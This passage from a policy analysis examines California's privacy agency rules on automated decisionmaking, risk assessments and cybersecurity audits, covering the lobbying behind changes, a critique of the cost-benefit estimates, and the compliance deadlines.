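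The agency remained interested in AI. Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) reported that the board offered at its May meeting to support SB-468 if the legislature amended it. The bill would require businesses that deploy high-risk AI systems to protect the personal information those systems process. The agency wanted the power to enforce the bill as well as to write rules under it. This is consistent with the board preferring to regulate AI with clearer permission from the legislature.

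SPSC's known part in this stage was in writing. The transcript lists 12 members of the public who spoke on 4 April, and SPSC's counsel, Andrew Kingman, is not one of them. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had all signed the joint letter with SPSC, did have speakers there. In June SPSC asked for a still shorter list of significant decisions, and the agency made no further substantive changes.

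### The objection from labor and consumer groups

On 16 April, EPIC (2025) announced that it had joined labor and consumer advocates in urging the agency to continue with the ADMT rules. EPIC wrote that the board had weakened the rules after facing "intense lobbying pressures" from businesses and technology companies, and after some state legislators had also pushed for weaker rules.

Board members openly acknowledged that they were responding to business. Drew Liebert said that companies "perhaps like Amazon" had legitimate concerns about essential goods and services and should be "quite pleased" by the change. Urban called the removal of behavioral advertising "a big deal" and hoped that commenters would recognize how responsive the board had been. One business speaker called that discussion "probably the first step in the right direction since this process began".

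The advocates were right to call these changes concessions, but that does not make all of them mistakes. Public comment is supposed to change rules, and businesses had found real problems. For example, nobody at the April meeting defended treating a hotel's lack of vacancies as a significant decision.

The advocates have a stronger case on monitoring at work. Mishal Khan, speaking for Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, told the board that California was the only place in the country where workers were starting to gain basic rights over their data. Khan asked for a broader definition of ADMT, better notice and a meaningful right to opt out. Mactaggart thought an opt-out from key cards or speed monitors in trucks was unworkable, but even he said employees should know when their employer is watching them. Kristen Anderson, an agency attorney, described a compromise at the meeting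 that would keep notice and access for this kind of profiling and drop only the opt-out.

Under the final ADMT rules, an employer that uses software to rate employees' work has to explain the ratings only if it uses them to make a significant decision without human involvement. Employees still receive the CCPA's general notice when their employer collects personal information.

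## Risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and their cost

A business with no duties under the ADMT rules may still have to assess the risks of what it does with personal information, or pay for a yearly cybersecurity audit. Those duties depend on how risky the processing is, regardless of whether software makes decisions.

### Risk assessments in the November 2024 draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed that a business complete a risk assessment before it did any of the following:

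- sold personal information, or shared it for advertising across different companies' sites;
- processed sensitive personal information, such as health details or precise location, except for payroll and similar personnel tasks;
- used ADMT for a significant decision or for extensive profiling;
- used personal information to train ADMT or artificial intelligence capable of certain uses, including identifying people and running large language models.

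The agency's examples included a dating app that shares its users' location, ethnicity and medical information with an analytics company, and a grocery chain that uses Wi-Fi to track shoppers' phones in its stores.

The business had to state its purpose precisely ("to improve our services" was too vague), identify the benefits and harms, and describe its safeguards. If the benefit was profit, it had to estimate the profit where possible. Every year it had to send the agency an executive's certification and a short version of each new or updated assessment. If the agency or the state attorney general demanded the full version, the business had ten business days to provide it.

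Section 7154 of the draft also banned any of these uses if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. This closely followed the CCPA's stated goal for risk assessments. But the business weighed them itself and could count its own benefits, so the ban would have mattered mainly when a regulator read an assessment and disagreed with it.

### What remains of the risk assessment rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed most of the triggers in the May 2025 draft and kept them narrow in the final text.

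| Use of personal information | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or sharing it | Covered | Covered |
| Processing sensitive information | Covered, except for some personnel tasks | Covered, with a further exception for accommodations the law requires |
| ADMT for significant decisions | Covered | Covered, under the narrower definitions |
| Observing workers, students and applicants | Profiling covered | Covered if software draws certain inferences about them |
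| Observing people in public | Profiling in any publicly accessible place covered | Covered only for inferences from presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic or place of worship |
| Behavioral advertising | Covered | Deleted |
| Training | Covered if the technology was capable of a listed use | Covered if the business intends a listed use; generative models and deepfakes deleted |

Deleting behavioral advertising changed the risk assessment rules less than it changed the ADMT rules. A shoe shop that shares its purchase records with another company for ads on other sites still needs a risk assessment, because sharing personal information is enough to require one.

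The agency also replaced the ban in section 7154 with a restatement of the CCPA's goal. A company that finds its processing does more harm than good no longer appears to break the risk assessment rules by going ahead with it.

A less obvious change makes such a decision harder to detect. Businesses must still identify benefits and harms, but they no longer have to record them in the report that regulators can demand. The report covers the purpose, the information, the safeguards and whether the business will proceed, so a regulator can see the decision but not how the business weighed the benefits against the harms. The agency says this change simplifies implementation, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the agency to make businesses submit assessments weighing benefits against risks.

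The yearly submission also requires much less information. Businesses now report how many assessments they did for each kind of processing and which categories of information were involved, and an executive certifies this under penalty of perjury. If asked for a full report, they have 30 calendar days to provide it.

SPSC got only part of what it asked for on risk assessments in June 2025. A business can reuse an assessment written for another jurisdiction only if it adds whatever is missing. The agency said it wanted to stop businesses from relying on less thorough assessments, and it included an example based on Colorado's rules. It did not confine yearly reporting to high-risk activities, but it classes every activity that triggers an assessment as a significant risk. It also kept training as one of those triggers. On legal privilege, the closest it came to SPSC's request was to let businesses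 leave out the names of the lawyers who advised them.

### Who needs an audit, and of what

The November 2024 draft required yearly audits from any business that earned at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also required them from any business above the CCPA's revenue threshold that had processed the personal information of 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of 50,000 consumers, in the previous year. The revenue threshold is about $26.62 million, according to *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, a guide to the final rules.

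The auditor could be an employee but had to be independent of the people running security. The draft listed 18 components to examine, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, staff training and recovery plans. If a component did not apply, the audit had to include an explanation of why the business did not need it and how its other safeguards gave at least equivalent security.

CalChamber, SPSC and the other signatories complained in the joint letter that these rules lacked "any kind of link" to the security frameworks companies already use. The draft named no framework, but it let a business use an existing audit that met all the requirements, or fill the gaps in one that did not. The business then had to explain, component by component, how the old audit met the new rules. For a company with a recent audit, this could have added a lot of paperwork without improving security much.

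The signatories object that the draft listed controls instead of starting from risk, and they are partly right. Having to justify every missing control each year would push a company toward adopting controls it might not need. But the draft listed the controls for auditors to examine and did not require companies to install any of them. It also called for a security program appropriate to a business's size and complexity, taking cost into account.

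Section 7124 of the draft required a business to submit only a written certification that it had completed its cybersecurity audit, stating the months covered and signed by a board member or top executive who had reviewed the findings. Nothing in the audit article required the business to submit the audit itself. The coalition's most alarming claim, that "annual submissions of the cybersecurity audits" to the agency would be "a massive cybersecurity risk" without data security controls, was therefore wrong. Stolen certifications would mostly reveal which companies had finished their audits.

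The fear made more sense for risk assessments, since businesses had to describe their safeguards in the short versions. Even there, the draft let them leave out details that would compromise their security. The signatories also doubted that staff could read so many submissions, which was a fair point about the short versions but not about brief certifications.

The final rules address the stronger objections. The auditor decides which of the listed components apply, nobody has to explain why the others don't, and the report covers only weaknesses that the auditor thinks increase the risk to personal information. The agency removed "zero trust architecture" from the list, which the draft had explained with the example of encrypting and authenticating connections within a company's own systems. The list still has 18 components because the agency split security awareness and training into two.

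As FPF (2025) summarized the final duty, a qualified executive must attest that an audit took place. The board no longer has to sign.

SPSC's own audit requests were less successful. The California Privacy Protection Agency had already refused requests to treat the use of a security framework as compliance, because using one does not amount to an independent and thorough audit. Instead, it added an example of a business reusing an audit based on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body. The distinction seems right, since a company can adopt a good framework and follow it badly.

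SPSC's proposal for a full audit only every three years conflicts with the CCPA's requirement of annual audits, unless the narrower reviews in between could count as audits. The agency also did not adopt SPSC's request to treat compliance as proof of reasonable care after a data breach. Adopting it would have limited a right to sue that the CCPA itself creates, even though SPSC wanted the agency's powers read narrowly.

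### Would the rules cost tens of billions?

The joint letter puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. It starts from the official estimate of $3.5 billion and about 100,000 lost jobs, and notes that this estimate left out businesses based outside California.

The official figures come from Behnke, Chang and colleagues' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024), which economists in Berkeley and Sacramento prepared for the California Privacy Protection Agency. The agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) puts the direct cost to 52,326 businesses at $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year after that.

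The omission is real, but it doesn't account for the signatories' figure. CalChamber had commissioned its own review of the estimate three months earlier. In that review, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) thought that including out-of-state businesses would add "potentially several billions of dollars" to the first-year cost. They mentioned tens of billions a year only for a different, much more speculative effect, in which the rules discourage companies from using ADMT and the state loses part of the growth expected from AI.

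The figure is easier to defend as a ten-year total. The agency's ten-year estimate for the November 2024 draft was $9.7 billion, so if out-of-state businesses had faced equal costs, the total would have approached $20 billion. But the signatories gave no period and compared their number with a first-year estimate. Their claim that the job figure was "low by orders of magnitude" is not credible, because two orders of magnitude would mean ten million lost jobs, more than half of all the jobs in California.

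Genest and Williams had better arguments about what the economists left out. The estimate used wages without benefits such as health insurance, and raising pay rates by 30% would add over $1 billion. The estimate also included the cost of putting an opt-out on a website, but not the cost of running a separate process for people who opted out.

### The missing decimal places in the benefits

The official case for the rules was that they would save far more than they cost, with benefits reaching about $66 billion a year by 2036. Nearly all of the projected benefit depends on a forecast of cybercrime losses, and Genest and Williams found a serious error in that forecast.

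For corporate data breaches, the economists divided the total rise in losses from 2016 to 2023, about 529%, by eight to get annual growth of 66.11%, then compounded that rate to forecast later losses. But compounding at 66.11% for seven years would have increased losses about 35-fold, and they actually grew about 6.3-fold. The correct rate is the seventh root of 6.29, minus one, or about 30%. With the same correction for the other crimes, the forecast for 2036 falls from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

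The correction alone does not show that the rules would cost more than they save. The economists multiplied their forecast by five to allow for unreported crime and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses. The same steps applied to the corrected forecast give savings of about $5.8 billion in 2036, still well above the agency's estimate of yearly costs.

However, both steps are doubtful. The multiplier of five comes from an FBI finding about ransomware, which made up only 1% of the losses in 2023. Without the multiplier, the savings are about $1.2 billion, close to the yearly cost. The 12.6% comes from an IBM report on companies with problems such as a shortage of security staff, and the report did not measure the effect of audits. One study in the economists' bibliography found no evidence that strong audit processes led to fewer successful attacks. The agency also expects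 benefits it could not quantify, such as less discrimination and more control for consumers, and these are a safer basis for defending the rules.

### The estimate for the final text

The California Privacy Protection Agency cut its ten-year cost estimate by half, from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

| Part of the rules | Estimated cost of the final text over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.44 billion | 71% |
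| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| ADMT | $448 million | 9% |
| Updates to existing rules | $328 million | 7% |

Some of the saving is real, because the California Privacy Protection Agency expects the ADMT rules to apply to only 10% of covered businesses, or 5,233 firms, and audits to take 25% fewer hours. But the agency also cut audit hours by a further 30% for businesses it had previously assumed were not using a security framework, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security. That lowers the estimate without changing what any business has to do. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* also still excludes out-of-state firms, again counting only "California businesses".

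Estimated costs fell by half, but predicted job losses in the first year fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. The agency now expects the rules to create 358,000 jobs by the tenth year, up from 233,000, but the joint letter mentioned only the losses.

The expected benefits also rose, although the final rules require less and start later. The estimate for the tenth year went from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, an increase of about 67%. That increase almost exactly matches one more year of growth at the mistaken rate for data breaches, so the agency seems to have moved its forecast forward a year without correcting the error.

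### Deadlines and the position in late 2026

The November 2024 draft gave every business 24 months from the effective date to finish its first audit. The final rules stagger the audits by revenue, on the reasoning that larger businesses can better afford to go first.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Rules take effect; new processing that triggers a risk assessment needs one before it starts |
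| 1 January 2027 | Compliance with the ADMT rules |
| 31 December 2027 | Risk assessments for processing that began before the rules took effect and continues |
| 1 April 2028 | First risk assessment submission, covering 2026 and 2027; first audit reports from businesses with revenue above $100 million |
| 1 April 2029 | First audit reports from businesses with $50 million to $100 million |
| 1 April 2030 | First audit reports from businesses with less than $50 million |

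Suppose an online retailer has $60 million in yearly revenue and holds personal information on 300,000 California customers. It exceeds both the revenue threshold and the 250,000-consumer threshold, so it needs an audit. If its revenue stays at that level, its first audit covers 2028, and both the report and the certification are due by 1 April 2029. Under the draft's 24-month deadline, with the same effective date, it would have had to finish 15 months earlier, by 1 January 2028. Risk assessments have no such delay. If the retailer started selling customer data in 2026, it needed to complete an assessment first.

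A business that materially changes its processing must update its risk assessment within 45 days. The 45-day limit and the 31 December 2027 date match the timetable SPSC proposed, but both seem to have been in the May text already, since the agency made no substantive changes after June.

As of early December 2026, the ADMT deadline is less than a month away. The first audit period for the largest businesses begins on the day of that deadline.

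In June 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency's rulemaking page still listed the rulemaking as complete, with the September 2025 text as the approved version and no later amendment. The page might not mention a lawsuit, so it does not show whether anyone has brought the court challenges that Mactaggart expected.
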